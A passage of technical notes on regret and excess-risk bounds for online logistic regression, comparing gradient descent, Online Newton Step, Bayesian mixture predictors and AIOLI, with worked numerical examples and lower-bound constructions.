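∇²f(θ) ⪰ α ∇f(θ) ∇f(θ)ᵀ,

which means that the left side minus the right side has no negative eigenvalue. In the direction of its gradient, f must curve upwards by at least α times the square of its slope.

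For logistic loss, write z = y⟨θ,x⟩, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). As a function of z, the loss has slope −(1 − p) and second derivative p(1 − p). The second derivative divided by the squared slope is

p/(1 − p) = exp(z),

the odds that θ gave to the label that occurred. This is 9 when p = 0.9 and 1/9 when p = 0.1. Since z can be as low as −B, the largest α that works everywhere is exp(−B), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for B = 20.

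Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi (2020) point out in *Efficient Improper Learning for Online Logistic Regression* that the ratio is this small only at the end of the range where the prediction is confident and wrong. The loss there is almost a straight line with slope 1, like the linear losses in the textbook's example.

Online Newton Step keeps a matrix Aₜ, which starts at λI and grows by gₜgₜᵀ each round. Its step is Aₜ⁻¹gₜ/γ, where γ is half the smaller of α and 1/(2B). It therefore takes short steps in directions where past gradients were large and longer ones elsewhere. If the step leaves the ball, the algorithm projects back, measuring distance with Aₜ.

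Exp-concavity improves the inequality from convexity to

(loss of θₜ) − (loss of u) ≤ ⟨gₜ, θₜ − u⟩ − (γ/2)⟨gₜ, θₜ − u⟩².

The subtracted square cancels the extra distance that comes from adding gₜgₜᵀ to the matrix. What remains is mainly the sum of gₜᵀAₜ⁻¹gₜ over all rounds, divided by 2γ. Each term is large only if gₜ points in a direction that earlier gradients have not covered, and with d directions the sum is at most d ln(1 + n/(dλ)). Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2025), in *A Simple, Optimal and Efficient Algorithm for Online Exp-Concave Optimization*, state the guarantee with its constants, which in the present notation is

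Regₙ ≤ (d/(2γ)) ln(1 + n/(dλ)) + γλB²/2.

For large B, 1/(2γ) is exp(B), so with λ fixed the regret bound is of order d·exp(B)·ln n. After online-to-batch conversion, the excess-risk bound is of order d·exp(B)·ln n / n. Here are both regret bounds for d = 10 and a million rounds, in nats and without constants:

| B | Gradient descent, B√n | Newton Step, d·exp(B)·ln n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 376 |
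| 3 | 3,000 | 2,775 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 20,504 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 3.0 million |
| 20 | 20,000 | 67 billion |

At B = 10 the Newton Step bound is larger than the total loss of always predicting 0.5. At B = 20 it allows an excess risk of 67,000 nats per example, although no predictor in the class can have a loss above about 20 nats on any example.

Newton Step can do better than this with a different λ. The formula holds for any λ, and λ = 4.9 × 10¹⁰ gives 20,000 nats at B = 20. With λ this large, the matrix hardly changes over a million rounds, so the algorithm is in effect gradient descent with step size 0.02. Newton Step can therefore match gradient descent's guarantee, but only by giving up its use of curvature.

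Wang and colleagues later made the method faster by postponing most of the projections, but their regret bound depends on α in the same way as the original bound, so it keeps the factor exp(B).

### The open problem of 2012

Newton Step's regret bound grows more slowly with n than gradient descent's, but faster with B. McMahan and Streeter (2012) asked in *Open Problem* whether one algorithm could have a regret bound of order log n times a polynomial in B. A bound of order √B + log n for a one-dimensional problem with labels ±1 gave them reason for optimism.

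Hazan and colleagues describe the algorithm behind that bound as a simple follow-the-leader method, which plays the weight with the smallest total loss on the past rounds. Their algorithm must somehow keep early weights small, because plain follow-the-leader would play θ = B after a single head and then lose about B nats on a tail, which is more than order √B.

"Labels ±1" here means that yx is always +1 or −1, so this is the coin problem of the previous section. There the add-one rule, a proper learner, has regret of at most 13.8 nats over a million rounds for any B. The open question was whether a similar bound holds when yx can take other values or has more than one dimension.

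### Three feature vectors and a hidden coin

Hazan and colleagues proved in 2014 that it does not. Their proof is for excess risk on independent data, and the result for regret follows from it. The main construction uses two-dimensional features that take only three values. All labels can be +1, because flipping the signs of both a feature vector and its label leaves the loss unchanged.

| Example | Feature vector | Probability | Direction of θ that lowers its loss |
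|---|---|---|---|
| common | (0, 1/B) | 1 − ρ | up |
| right | (1, −1)/√2 | ρ(1 ± ε)/2 | right and down |
| left | (−1, −1)/√2 | ρ(1 ∓ ε)/2 | left and down |

Because ρ is at most 1/B, right and left examples are rare. The upper signs define a distribution tilted towards right examples, and the lower signs define one tilted towards left examples.

With no tilt (ε = 0), the proof sets ρ so that the best weight vector is (0, 0.9B). For B = 20, this is (0, 18), and ρ is 0.020. Each common example pulls θ up only weakly, because its feature vector is short, but there are about 49 common examples for every rare one. At (0, 18), the model assigns probability 0.71 to the label of a common example and 3 × 10⁻⁶ to the label of a rare one, for a loss of 12.7 nats on the rare example.

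The model is confident and wrong on the rare examples, so its losses there are nearly linear in θ. If θ moves to the right, the change in loss on the right examples almost exactly cancels the change on the left examples, and the losses on the common examples don't depend on θ's horizontal coordinate. The risk is therefore almost flat in that direction. For B = 20, it changes by less than 0.00001 between θ = (−8, 18) and θ = (8, 18).

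On such a flat surface a small tilt matters a great deal. If right examples are slightly more frequent, the risk falls steadily as θ moves right. Hazan and colleagues prove that every θ with a horizontal coordinate of zero or less then has excess risk of at least ε/20. The argument has two steps:

- For these θ, the tilt can only raise the risk, so their risk is at least the minimum for the untilted distribution.
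- At (0.3B, 0.9B), the risk under the tilted distribution is at least ε/20 below that minimum.

By symmetry, if left examples are more frequent, every θ with a horizontal coordinate of zero or more has excess risk of at least ε/20.

Now suppose that some proper learner had expected excess risk below ε/80 on both tilted distributions. A proper learner's excess risk is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it would be below ε/20 with probability at least 3/4. The sign of the learner's horizontal coordinate would then reveal the direction of the tilt. But the direction of the tilt is the bias of a coin that shows "right" with probability (1 + ε)/2 or (1 − ε)/2. Telling these apart takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, and only a fraction ρ ≤ 1/B of the examples are tosses. The learner therefore needs on the order of B/ε² examples. Solving for ε gives the lower bound: for any proper learner,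 there is a distribution on which its expected excess risk is at least of order

√(B/n),

provided that n is at most of order exp(B). Any dimension above one can contain the same construction. Gradient descent's guarantee is B/√n, so its rate is within a factor of √B of the best possible for proper learners.

The class is badly misspecified for this distribution, since the true probability of the label +1 is always 1 and no member of the class comes close to that on rare examples. An improper learner could give +1 a probability near 1 on every example. Many practitioners prefer logistic loss to the piecewise-linear hinge loss because logistic loss is smooth and strictly convex. Hazan and colleagues stress that, in the worst case, these properties bring no faster rate than a generic non-smooth loss has until the sample is exponentially large in B.

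### The lower bound at B = 20

Without constants, √(B/n) is 0.0045 in the running setting. The proof's constant of 1/1300 would reduce this to about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The proof also requires a tilt between 100·exp(−0.42B) and 1/(10B). For B = 20 the lower limit is 0.021 and the upper limit is 0.005, so no tilt satisfies both, and the theorem with its stated constants does not cover the running setting.

A direct calculation shows that the construction still works there. A million examples contain about 20,000 rare ones. With a tilt of ε = 0.0053 towards the right, right examples outnumber left ones by 106 on average, but the standard deviation of the difference is 142. Left examples are therefore in the majority in about 23% of samples, and even the best test of the tilt's direction is wrong that often. For any θ, the excess risks under the two tilted distributions add up to at least 2 × 0.00064,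 because the two risks add up to twice the untilted risk. Every proper learner therefore has an expected excess risk of at least 2 × 0.23 × 0.00064 ≈ 0.0003 on one of the two distributions.

The smallest excess risk a proper learner can guarantee in the running setting is thus between 0.0003 and 0.02. Even 0.0003 is about 60 times the 0.000005 that the regular-case formula d/(2n) gives for maximum likelihood with ten parameters, and this problem needs only two.

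### From excess risk to regret

Online-to-batch conversion turns the lower bound on excess risk into one on regret. If a proper learner had regret below M on every sequence, the average of its weight vectors would be a proper predictor with expected excess risk below M/n on every distribution. Since the excess risk must be at least of order √(B/n) on some distribution, M must be at least of order n√(B/n) = √(Bn). Ignoring constants, this is 4,472 nats in the running setting.

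With B = 20 and the untilted distribution, a learner that knows the distribution and plays (0, 18) in every round has zero excess risk. Among 20,000 rare examples, right and left typically differ in number by about 113 by chance. The comparator can move 8.7 toward whichever side has more, which gains 8.7/√2 ≈ 6.2 nats for every surplus example. The learner's expected regret is about 680 nats, after subtracting 14 nats because the losses are not quite linear. This regret is the last term of the identity in the first section, and it would be about 1 nat in a regular model with two parameters.

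No proper learner can do better than 680 nats on this distribution, since none can have a lower risk than (0, 18). For learners that may output any probability, the leading term of Shamir's upper bound on minimax regret is only about 76 nats in the running setting, even with ten parameters. Jézéquel and colleagues simulated data from Hazan and colleagues' distribution and found that the regret of their own improper algorithm grew logarithmically, while that of a standard regularised version of follow-the-leader did not.

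The 2014 lower bound still stands for proper learners. In their April 2026 comparison of methods, Di Gennaro and colleagues summarise it as regret of order √n once B is at least of order log n. They list regret bounds of B√n for gradient descent and d·exp(B)·log n for Newton Step. For a million rounds, ln n is 13.8, so B = 20 is within the range where the lower bound applies.

### One dimension

With a single weight, Hazan and colleagues find a different rate. Their construction again uses a common example and a rare one, with all labels +1:

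- the common example has a small positive feature, s = √ε/B
- the rare example has a feature close to −1, namely −(1 − s/2), and probability s/2 ± ε/B

For θ between B/2 and B, the loss on a rare example is close to the straight line (1 − s/2)θ, and the loss on a common example is close to ln 2 − sθ/2 + s²θ²/8. Without the tilt, the linear parts cancel on average and leave a curve of about εθ²/(8B²), which rises by only 0.09ε between B/2 and B. A tilt adds about ±εθ/B, which changes by ε/2 over the same interval, so the sign of the tilt determines which end has lower risk. The excess risk is at least ε/20 for every θ above 3B/4 under one tilt, and for every θ below 3B/4 under the other.

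A learner with low excess risk under both tilts could again tell which way a coin is biased, but this bias is easier to detect. Among n examples, about n√ε/(2B) are rare, and this number varies by chance by about its square root. The expected number differs by 2nε/B between the two tilts. This difference exceeds the chance variation once n is of order B/ε^1.5, so the lower bound is of order (B/n)^(2/3) on excess risk and B^(2/3) n^(1/3) on regret.

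The rate is faster in one dimension than in two because the examples that hold θ in place also supply curvature along the only direction. Examples with a small feature s must balance the rare examples, and they add a term s²θ²/8 to the loss. To keep that term from outweighing the tilt, the proof must shrink s as ε shrinks. This makes the rare examples rarer, so a given shift in their frequency is easier to detect. In two dimensions, the common examples hold θ in place vertically, while the tilt acts horizontally, where there is almost no curvature.

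Hazan and colleagues also give an algorithm with regret of order B³n^(1/3), so the exponent of n is exact. Their algorithm replaces each loss with a simpler function that equals it at the current weight and lies below it elsewhere. Each replacement is either quadratic everywhere or straight on one side of zero and quadratic on the other. The algorithm then plays the weight that minimises the sum of these functions plus a small penalty on θ². Ignoring constants, its regret bound is 800,000 nats in the running setting, which is worse than always predicting 0.5. Gradient descent has a better bound here, 20,000 nats, although that bound grows faster with n. The lower bounds are about 740 nats for regret and 0.0007 for excess risk.

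### Why logarithmic regret is still possible for very long sequences

The lower bound grows like √n but holds only while n is at most of order exp(B), so it is consistent with Newton Step's regret growing only like log n. In that range, √(Bn) is far below d·exp(B)·ln n. Hazan and colleagues regard this as the range that matters for reasonable values of B.

The restriction on n comes from the small curvature that the rare examples retain. At (0, 18), the second derivative of the untilted risk in the horizontal direction is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. When ε is large compared with this curvature, the tilt moves the best weight vector a long way, and the excess risk is proportional to ε. When ε is much smaller than the curvature, the best weight vector stays close to (0, 18), and the excess risk is proportional to ε². The tilts that cannot be detected from a sample shrink like 1/√n, so the rate changes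 from 1/√n to 1/n as n grows.

The constant in front of 1/n is very large. For maximum likelihood it is half the trace of H⁻¹G, by the formula in the first section. That trace would be 2 in a well-specified model with two parameters, but for this distribution with B = 20 it is about 337,000, nearly all from the horizontal direction. The quadratic approximation behind the formula becomes accurate only when n is well above 10¹³, because for smaller samples the fitted weight vector is too far from (0, 18). Ignoring constants, the general guarantee for Newton Step falls below that of gradient descent only after about 10²⁰ rounds.

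Some earlier results seemed to avoid exponential factors. Hazan and colleagues discuss an algorithm by Bach with excess risk of order B⁴/(μn), where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the risk at the best weight vector. But μ can be exponentially small in B. On the untilted distribution it is the 3 × 10⁻⁸ found above, and the bound for a million examples is about 5 million nats. When the features are well spread and the best weight vector is short, μ is not small, and even maximum likelihood, a proper method, can have excess risk close to d/(2n).

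## Averaging many logistic models: small regret and what it gives for fresh data

The √n lower bounds apply to learners that choose one weight vector before they see the features. A mixture predictor instead sees the features first, then averages the probabilities that all the weight vectors give. In the running setting, this lowers the guaranteed regret from 20,000 nats to less than 100, and lowers the guarantee on expected excess risk by the same factor. The drawback is that averaging takes more computation.

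### Mixability

Suppose several models each give a probability to the next label, and the learner has to combine them into one forecast. A loss is η-mixable if, for any set of forecasts and any weights on them, there is a single forecast q that satisfies

weighted average of exp(−η · loss of each forecast) ≤ exp(−η · loss of q)

whichever label occurs. Vovk introduced this condition in the 1990s and showed that it limits the regret against N models to (ln N)/η for any number of rounds.

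Logistic loss satisfies the condition with η = 1. For this loss, exp(−loss) is the probability that a forecast gave to the label that occurred, so the left side is the average of those probabilities. If q gives each label its average probability, then exp(−loss of q) equals that same average, so the two sides are equal for both labels. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018) gave this short proof in *Logistic Regression: The Importance of Being Improper* and wrote that they knew of no earlier publication of it.

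Exp-concavity, the condition behind Online Newton Step, is more restrictive because the combined forecast has to come from the average weight vector. For example, take x = 1 and two equally weighted models, θ = −20 and θ = 0. The average weight is −10, and the average probability of +1 is 0.25. If the label is +1, the average weight loses 10 nats and the average probability loses 1.39. If the label is −1, the average weight loses almost nothing and the average probability loses 0.29. So averaging probabilities loses slightly more when the confident model is right and much less when it is wrong.

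### The mixture algorithm

Let p_θ(y | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−y⟨θ,x⟩)) be the probability that the weight vector θ gives to label y. The algorithm starts from a prior density π(θ) over weight vectors. In round t it does the following:

1. It gives each θ a weight ρₜ(θ) proportional to π(θ) · ∏ₛ p_θ(yₛ | xₛ), where the product runs over the past rounds s < t.
2. It sees xₜ and predicts label y with probability qₜ(y | xₜ) = ∫ ρₜ(θ) p_θ(y | xₜ) dθ.
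3. It sees yₜ and multiplies every weight by p_θ(yₜ | xₜ), then rescales the weights so that they integrate to 1.

This is Bayesian prediction, with ρₜ as the posterior. But the regret bound does not assume that any θ generated the labels.

The integral in step 2 is a ratio. Its numerator is the likelihood of the first t labels, averaged over the prior, and its denominator is the same average for the first t − 1 labels. Multiplying the predictions of all rounds cancels everything except the last numerator, so the learner's total loss is

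−ln ∫ π(θ) ∏ₜ p_θ(yₜ | xₜ) dθ.

For example, a mixture starts with equal weights on two models, θ = 0 and θ = 2. In each of three rounds, x = 1 and the label is +1. The models give the three labels joint probabilities of 0.125 and 0.683. The mixture's successive predictions are 0.690, 0.743 and 0.788, and their product is 0.404, the average of the two models' joint probabilities. The mixture's regret against θ = 2 is 0.53 nats.

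With N equally weighted models, the average likelihood is at least 1/N times the best model's, so the regret is at most ln N. For 1,000 models that is 6.9 nats, however long the sequence. A ball of weight vectors contains infinitely many models, and each has zero prior mass, so the bound for logistic regression has to use the prior mass of a neighbourhood of good vectors.

### The prior mass near the best weight vector

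Let θ̂ be the weight vector of length at most B with the smallest total loss on the whole sequence, and let L̂ be that loss. Suppose the features have length at most 1 and the prior is uniform over a ball of radius B + r, where r is small. The ball of radius r around θ̂ lies inside the prior's ball and contains a fraction (r/(B + r))ᵈ of the prior mass.

The vectors in this small ball predict nearly as well as θ̂. Moving from θ̂ by a vector v changes the total loss by a linear term and a second-order term. The second derivative of the loss in the log-odds, p(1 − p), is at most 1/4, so the second-order term is at most n‖v‖²/8. The linear term has opposite signs at v and −v, so it does not raise the loss on at least half of the small ball. That half has a total loss of at most L̂ + nr²/8. The average likelihood is therefore at least

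½ · (r/(B + r))ᵈ · exp(−L̂ − nr²/8),

and taking minus the logarithm gives

Regₙ ≤ d ln(1 + B/r) + nr²/8 + ln 2.

With r = 2√(d/n), the bound becomes

Regₙ ≤ d ln(1 + (B/2)√(n/d)) + d/2 + ln 2,

which is of order d ln(Bn/d) when d is fixed. In the running setting, r is 0.0063 and the bound is 86 nats.

The first term grows like (d/2) ln n. In *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm*, Wu, Heidari and colleagues (2022) prove a bound of this form for any class whose log-probabilities have bounded second derivatives in θ. They also show that bounded first derivatives are not enough, because some classes that have them force a regret of about d ln n.

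The original proof by Foster and colleagues uses only the slope of the loss, so it needs a much smaller neighbourhood of θ̂, with a radius of about 10⁻⁵ in the running setting. That smaller neighbourhood holds less prior mass. Their stated bound, 5d ln(Bn/d + e), is 725 nats here.

### The choice of prior and the open problem

Kakade and Ng had analysed Bayesian prediction in this way in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms* (2005), seven years before McMahan and Streeter posed their open problem. They used a normal prior centred at zero. If λ is its standard deviation in each direction, the argument gives

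Regₙ ≤ (d/2) ln(1 + nλ²/(4d)) + B²/(2λ²).

Di Gennaro and colleagues write out a proof for λ = B. It replaces the small ball with a narrow normal distribution around θ̂, over which the linear term averages to zero. The last term of the bound is the price of a comparator far from the centre of the prior. In the running setting, the bound depends on λ as follows:

- λ = 1: 251 nats, of which 200 come from the last term
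- λ = B/√d = 6.3: 74 nats
- λ = B = 20: 81 nats

Shamir credits Kakade and Ng with what seems to be the first logarithmic bound of this kind for logistic regression, but notes that the last term can dominate under some priors. A prior that widens with B avoids this.

Foster and colleagues made the link to McMahan and Streeter's open problem, which had asked for regret polynomial in B. The mixture does better, since its regret grows only with log B, but the learner has to be improper. They thank Kakade for pointing out that the earlier Bayesian analysis gives the same bound when the prior variance is B²/d, the second case above. They also prove that the log B cannot be removed for most values of B.

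### Why the lower bound for proper learners does not apply

The proof by Hazan and colleagues needs a learner whose excess risk is never negative and whose weight vector has a horizontal coordinate. A mixture predictor meets neither condition.

On the untilted distribution with B = 20, the best weight vector, (0, 18), has a loss of 12.7 nats on each rare example. Another predictor averages the probabilities evenly over the vectors in the class whose second coordinate is 18, from (−8.7, 18) to (8.7, 18). Vectors near the right end contribute most of the average on right examples, and vectors near the left end contribute most on left examples. Both kinds of rare example therefore get a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, a loss of 9.1 nats. The loss on the common examples does not change. Since 2% of the examples are rare, the average has a risk about 0.07 nats lower than that of the best weight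 vector, so its excess risk is negative.

The mixture algorithm doesn't keep this even average, because its posterior moves towards vectors that favour whichever kind of rare example has appeared more often. Suppose one kind has appeared 113 more times than the other, which is typical after a million rounds. If we treat the losses on rare examples as exactly linear, the best vector on the segment gains 697 nats over (0, 18). A mixture with a uniform prior on the segment gains about 7 nats less, which is its regret against that vector.

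For the full two-dimensional class, the normal prior with λ = B/√2 guarantees regret of at most 18 nats on every sequence, while no proper learner can get below 680 nats on this distribution. The mixture can do better because it is given x before it predicts, and its log-odds are a nonlinear function of x that no single weight vector can reproduce.

### Expected excess risk on fresh data

Online-to-batch conversion applies unchanged to the mixture and gives an expected excess risk of order d ln(Bn)/n, which is 0.00017 in the running example, ignoring constants. Dividing the explicit regret bound of 81 nats by n gives 0.00008.

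This bound is about a quarter of 0.0003, the smallest that any proper learner can guarantee in the two-parameter construction by Hazan and colleagues. It holds for every distribution, even with ten parameters.

Averaging the successive predictors means storing n posteriors. To avoid this, Jézéquel and colleagues pick one of the n rounds uniformly at random and keep only that round's predictor. The expected risk of this predictor is the mean of the n risks, so the same bound follows without using the convexity of the loss. If the learner picks the round in advance, it can stop training there.

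The guarantee is still 16 times the 0.000005 that d/(2n) gives in the regular case, mainly because of the logarithm. Di Gennaro and colleagues point out that a factor of log n is not optimal for fresh data. The bound is also on the mean over samples, and Foster and colleagues needed a more elaborate procedure to get a high-probability bound.

### What the predictions cost to compute

The average over weight vectors has no closed form. Foster and colleagues approximate it by drawing random weight vectors from the posterior with a Markov chain and averaging their probabilities. The logarithm of the posterior density is concave, and for such densities several samplers run in polynomial time. For the sampler that they work out as an example, the number of evaluations of the posterior density behind one draw is of order

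B⁶ · max(d, Bn)¹² / ε¹²,

where ε is the allowed error in the distribution of the draw. They state plainly that the algorithm is not practical.

Di Gennaro and colleagues give a total running time of B¹⁸n³⁷, treating d as a constant. In an earlier comparison, Jézéquel and colleagues give B⁶n¹²(Bn + d)¹², which is about B¹⁸n²⁴ for large n. The choice of ε can explain much of the difference. One draw with ε = 1/n takes time B¹⁸n²⁴, and n draws with ε = 1/n² take time B¹⁸n³⁷.

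The table compares the learners for d = 10, B = 20 and a million rounds. The running times are worst-case orders that omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Regret bound, order | Regret bound, nats | Total cost, order | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | B√n | 20,000 | n | 10⁶ |
| Newton Step | d·exp(B)·ln n | 67 billion (without constants) | n | 10⁶ |
| AIOLI | dB ln n | 2,601 | nB² | 4 × 10⁸ |
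| Mixture, uniform prior | d ln(Bn) | 86 | B¹⁸n³⁷ | 3 × 10²⁴⁵ |
| Mixture, normal prior | d ln(Bn) | 81 | B³n⁵ | 8 × 10³³ |

### AIOLI: a cheaper improper learner

AIOLI, the algorithm of Jézéquel and colleagues, predicts with a single weight vector, but it is improper because it picks that vector after seeing xₜ.

*Curvature that depends on the round.* Like Newton Step, AIOLI replaces each past loss with a quadratic function that equals the loss at the weight vector played and lies below it for every comparator in the ball. Newton Step gives all of these quadratics the same curvature parameter, which is of order exp(−B). AIOLI uses

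ηₛ = exp(yₛŷₛ)/(1 + B),

where ŷₛ is the log-odds it predicted in round s. The numerator is the odds it gave to the label that occurred. If the prediction had the correct sign, ηₛ is at least 1/(1 + B), which is 0.048 for B = 20. The parameter is tiny only after a confident mistake. With odds of exp(−10), for example, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

*Two virtual labels.* In round t, AIOLI minimises the sum of the past quadratics, a small penalty ‖θ‖²/B², and two extra terms:

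ln(1 + exp(−⟨θ,xₜ⟩)) + ln(1 + exp(⟨θ,xₜ⟩)).

These are the losses of θ on the new example under each possible label, +1 and −1. The learner includes both because it doesn't yet know which label will occur. Together they pull the prediction towards probability 1/2, most strongly when the past data alone would produce an extreme prediction.

The virtual labels remove the exponential factor because one of them is always correct. Suppose the learner makes a confident mistake in round t. It had already counted the loss on the true label when it chose its weight vector. The other virtual label has almost no effect, because its gradient is smaller than that of the true label by a factor equal to the odds, exp(yₜŷₜ). In the analysis, the contribution of round t to the regret is therefore at most

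(1 + B) · (ηₜ/2) · gₜᵀAₜ⁻¹gₜ,

where gₜ is the gradient and Aₜ is the matrix of accumulated curvature. A confident mistake adds little curvature to Aₜ, but the same small ηₜ now multiplies its cost. Summing over the rounds gives

Regₙ ≤ d(1 + B) ln(1 + nB²/(8d(1 + B))) + 1.

This is 2,601 nats in the running setting, so the expected excess risk is at most 0.0026. With d = 10 and B = 20, the bound is smaller than gradient descent's B√n once n exceeds about 6,000. It is still about 30 times the mixture's bound, because B is a factor rather than inside the logarithm. Jézéquel and colleagues leave open whether AIOLI itself can achieve d ln(Bn).

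AIOLI needs little computation because it summarises past rounds in a d × d matrix and a vector, which take about d² operations per round to update. The minimisation then reduces to a two-dimensional problem, which gradient descent solves in about (4 + B²) steps, times a logarithmic factor. In the running setting, the theoretical step count is about 21,000 per round, so a million rounds take about 2 × 10¹⁰ very small steps, which an ordinary computer can do.

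### A normal prior and Langevin sampling

Di Gennaro and colleagues return to the mixture and make the sampling easier by choosing a normal prior. With a uniform prior on a ball, the sampler in the earlier computation estimates has to project back whenever it steps outside the ball. A normal prior removes this step because it has no boundary. It also adds ‖θ‖²/(2B²) to minus the logarithm of the posterior density, so the curvature is at least 1/B² in every direction. The amount of computation needed for sampling depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, which is at most 1 + B²(t − 1)/4 in round t, or 10⁸ at the end of the running setting.

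The sampler is the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. It moves a weight vector a short step in the direction that raises the posterior density, adds random noise, and then accepts or rejects the move by a rule that makes the posterior the long-run distribution. Each round starts from the previous round's samples. Since a single new example can shift the posterior considerably, the algorithm brings in its likelihood gradually, through intermediate distributions whose number is proportional to B. Finally, it averages the samples' probabilities and mixes the result with a tiny amount of the 50:50 forecast, so that no label gets a probability near zero.

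With high probability, these approximations add only about 2 nats to the regret bound. But the proof uses about 32n³ ln(n/δ) independent samples in each round, where δ is the allowed failure probability. For a million rounds and δ = 0.01, this is about 6 × 10²⁰ samples per round. The proof uses so many because logarithmic loss is sensitive to errors in small probabilities. When the average probability is close to 1/n, the samples have to determine it with a relative error of about 1/n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total computation is of order B³n⁵, since there are n rounds, about n³ samples per round, and order B³n computation per sample.

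This improves greatly on B¹⁸n³⁷ but is still impractical for a million rounds, since 8 × 10³³ steps would take about 250 million years at 10¹⁸ steps per second.

A constant number of Markov chains worked well in the experiments. The total computation is then of order n², because each step goes through all past examples. On the first 2,000 examples of three standard classification data sets, in five random orders, the mixture had a slightly lower average loss than AIOLI after tuning, and both did better than gradient descent and Newton Step. A second experiment set the parameters from B as the theory suggests and compared losses after 1,000 rounds. AIOLI did better for very small B, and the mixture did better for larger B.

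These results are only weak evidence about worst-case regret, since real data in random order is far from an adversarial sequence, and the regret guarantee does not cover the constant number of chains. No known method has both a proven regret of order d ln(Bn) and computation close to AIOLI's. The paper suggests that rescaling the sampler's steps to the shape of the posterior might stop the computation from depending on B. It also proves a regret bound for linearly separable data that stops growing with B, although the computation needed for sampling keeps growing.

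### Lower bounds, and what changes when d grows with n

No learner can improve much on the (d/2) ln n in the mixture's regret. Shamir proves this using a grid of weight vectors from the class, spaced far enough apart that one can tell from the labels which vector generated them. A learner must predict well whichever vector that is, and to leading order its regret is at least the logarithm of the number of grid points. As with the coin, the labels can distinguish about √n values of a single weight, so a grid over d weights has about n^(d/2) points, and the logarithm of that is (d/2) ln n.

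The exact form depends on which limit the weights satisfy. Write γ = B/ln n, which is 1.45 in the running setting. For features whose entries all lie between −1 and 1, and for d small compared with n, Shamir's leading terms are:

| Limit on the weights | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| each weight at most B in absolute value | (d/2) ln(γn/d) | (d/2) ln(B²n) |
| Euclidean length at most B | (d/2) ln(γn/d²) | (d/2) ln(B²n/d) |
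| absolute values sum to at most B | (d/2) ln(γn/d³) | (d/2) ln(B²n/d²) |

If all d weights are equal, the limits allow each to be as large as B in the first row, B/√d in the second and B/d in the third. A looser limit gives a larger class with more distinguishable vectors, so the regret is higher.

If the features have Euclidean length at most 1, as in the running setting, each logarithm gains another factor of d in its denominator. The Euclidean row then gives the 36 and 76 nats mentioned earlier. The gap between them is (d/2) ln(Bd ln n), which hardly changes as n grows. For weights of length at most 1, Wu and colleagues recover Shamir's dependence on n and d by bounding the Shtarkov sum, so their lower bounds hold even for a learner that knows all the features in advance.

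These formulas change when d grows with n. For Euclidean limits on both weights and features, the lower bound (d/2) ln(γn/d³) is useful only while d is below about (γn)^(1/3), which is 113 for a million rounds. Above that, the formula is negative. The regret cannot fall as d grows, because a class with more weights contains the classes with fewer, so the lower bound stays at order (γn)^(1/3). The upper bound keeps growing until d is of order B√n, or 20,000 here. From then on it is about d/2, with no factor of ln n.

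For very large d, the better upper bound does not depend on d at all. In the bound for a normal prior, ln(1 + u) is at most u, so the first term is at most nλ²/8 in any dimension. Choosing λ² = 2B/√n then gives

Regₙ ≤ B√n/2,

which is 10,000 nats in the running setting, half of gradient descent's bound. The prior is now much narrower, with λ = 0.2 instead of 6.3, because with so many directions the learner cannot afford to spread its prior mass widely in all of them.

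Shamir gets very different results when the limits apply to each weight and each feature separately. If d is at least of order √n, every algorithm has regret of at least order √n ln n on some sequence. When the absolute values of the weights sum to at most B, a Bayesian mixture over a grid of weight vectors has regret that grows more slowly than d once d exceeds order B√n. Shamir considers this limit on the sum realistic for problems with many yes-or-no features, most of them absent from any one example, such as predicting clicks on advertisements.

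## Finding a threshold: impossible against an adversary, easy with random data

The mixture predictor's regret grows only like ln B. Against an adversary, no learner can entirely avoid growth with B, and if the weights have no limit, no learner can guarantee less regret than always predicting 0.5. When the data are independent draws, a learner can achieve an expected excess risk of order d ln n / n for every distribution, even with no limit on the weights. Finding a cut-off on a line illustrates both results.

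### The halving adversary

Each example is a point z between 0 and 1. Its label is +1 if z lies above an unknown cut-off c and −1 if it lies below. Logistic regression with features (1, z) and weights (−sc, s) assigns log-odds s(z − c) to the label +1. As the slope s grows, the predicted probability approaches a step function at c.

The adversary keeps track of the interval that can still contain the cut-off. In each round it does the following:

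1. It presents the midpoint of the interval.
2. It looks at the learner's two probabilities and picks the label with the lower one. That probability is at most 1/2, so the learner loses at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.
3. If the label is +1, the cut-off must lie below the midpoint, and the adversary keeps the left half. If it is −1, the adversary keeps the right half.

After 20 rounds the learner has lost at least 13.9 nats, and the remaining interval has length 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth. A comparator can have its cut-off at the centre of this interval and a slope of 2²³. The two nearest points that the adversary can have presented are 2⁻²¹ from the cut-off, and all others are at least three times as far. The comparator therefore gives the correct label log-odds of at least 4 at every point, and its total loss is below 0.04 nats, so the regret is at least 13.8 nats. Unless all 20 labels agree, the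 comparator needs a slope this large, to within a small factor, because its log-odds must change sign between two points only 2⁻²⁰ apart.

| Rounds | Learner's loss, at least | Remaining interval | Slope for a comparator loss below 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.031 | 256 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.00098 | 8,192 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.4 million |
| 50 | 34.7 | 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ |

If B has no limit, this can go on for n rounds. The learner then loses at least n ln 2 nats, while a steep enough comparator's loss is arbitrarily close to zero. Always predicting 0.5 loses exactly n ln 2, so the minimax regret is n ln 2, or 693,147 nats for a million rounds. However, a million rounds would require features with a million binary digits. A computer that stores numbers to 16 significant digits runs out of midpoints after roughly 50 rounds, when the learner has lost about 35 nats.

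The adversary does not need to see the learner's probabilities. It can pick each label by a fair coin flip, and then the expected loss is at least ln 2 per round whatever the learner predicts. Some cut-off still fits every label, because the adversary chooses each new point based on the earlier labels. In effect, the cut-off's binary digits encode the whole label sequence. This is an extreme case of the pattern in Abernethy and colleagues' formula, because the next outcome is as hard to predict as possible and yet a fixed choice does perfectly in hindsight.

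### What a limit on the weights changes

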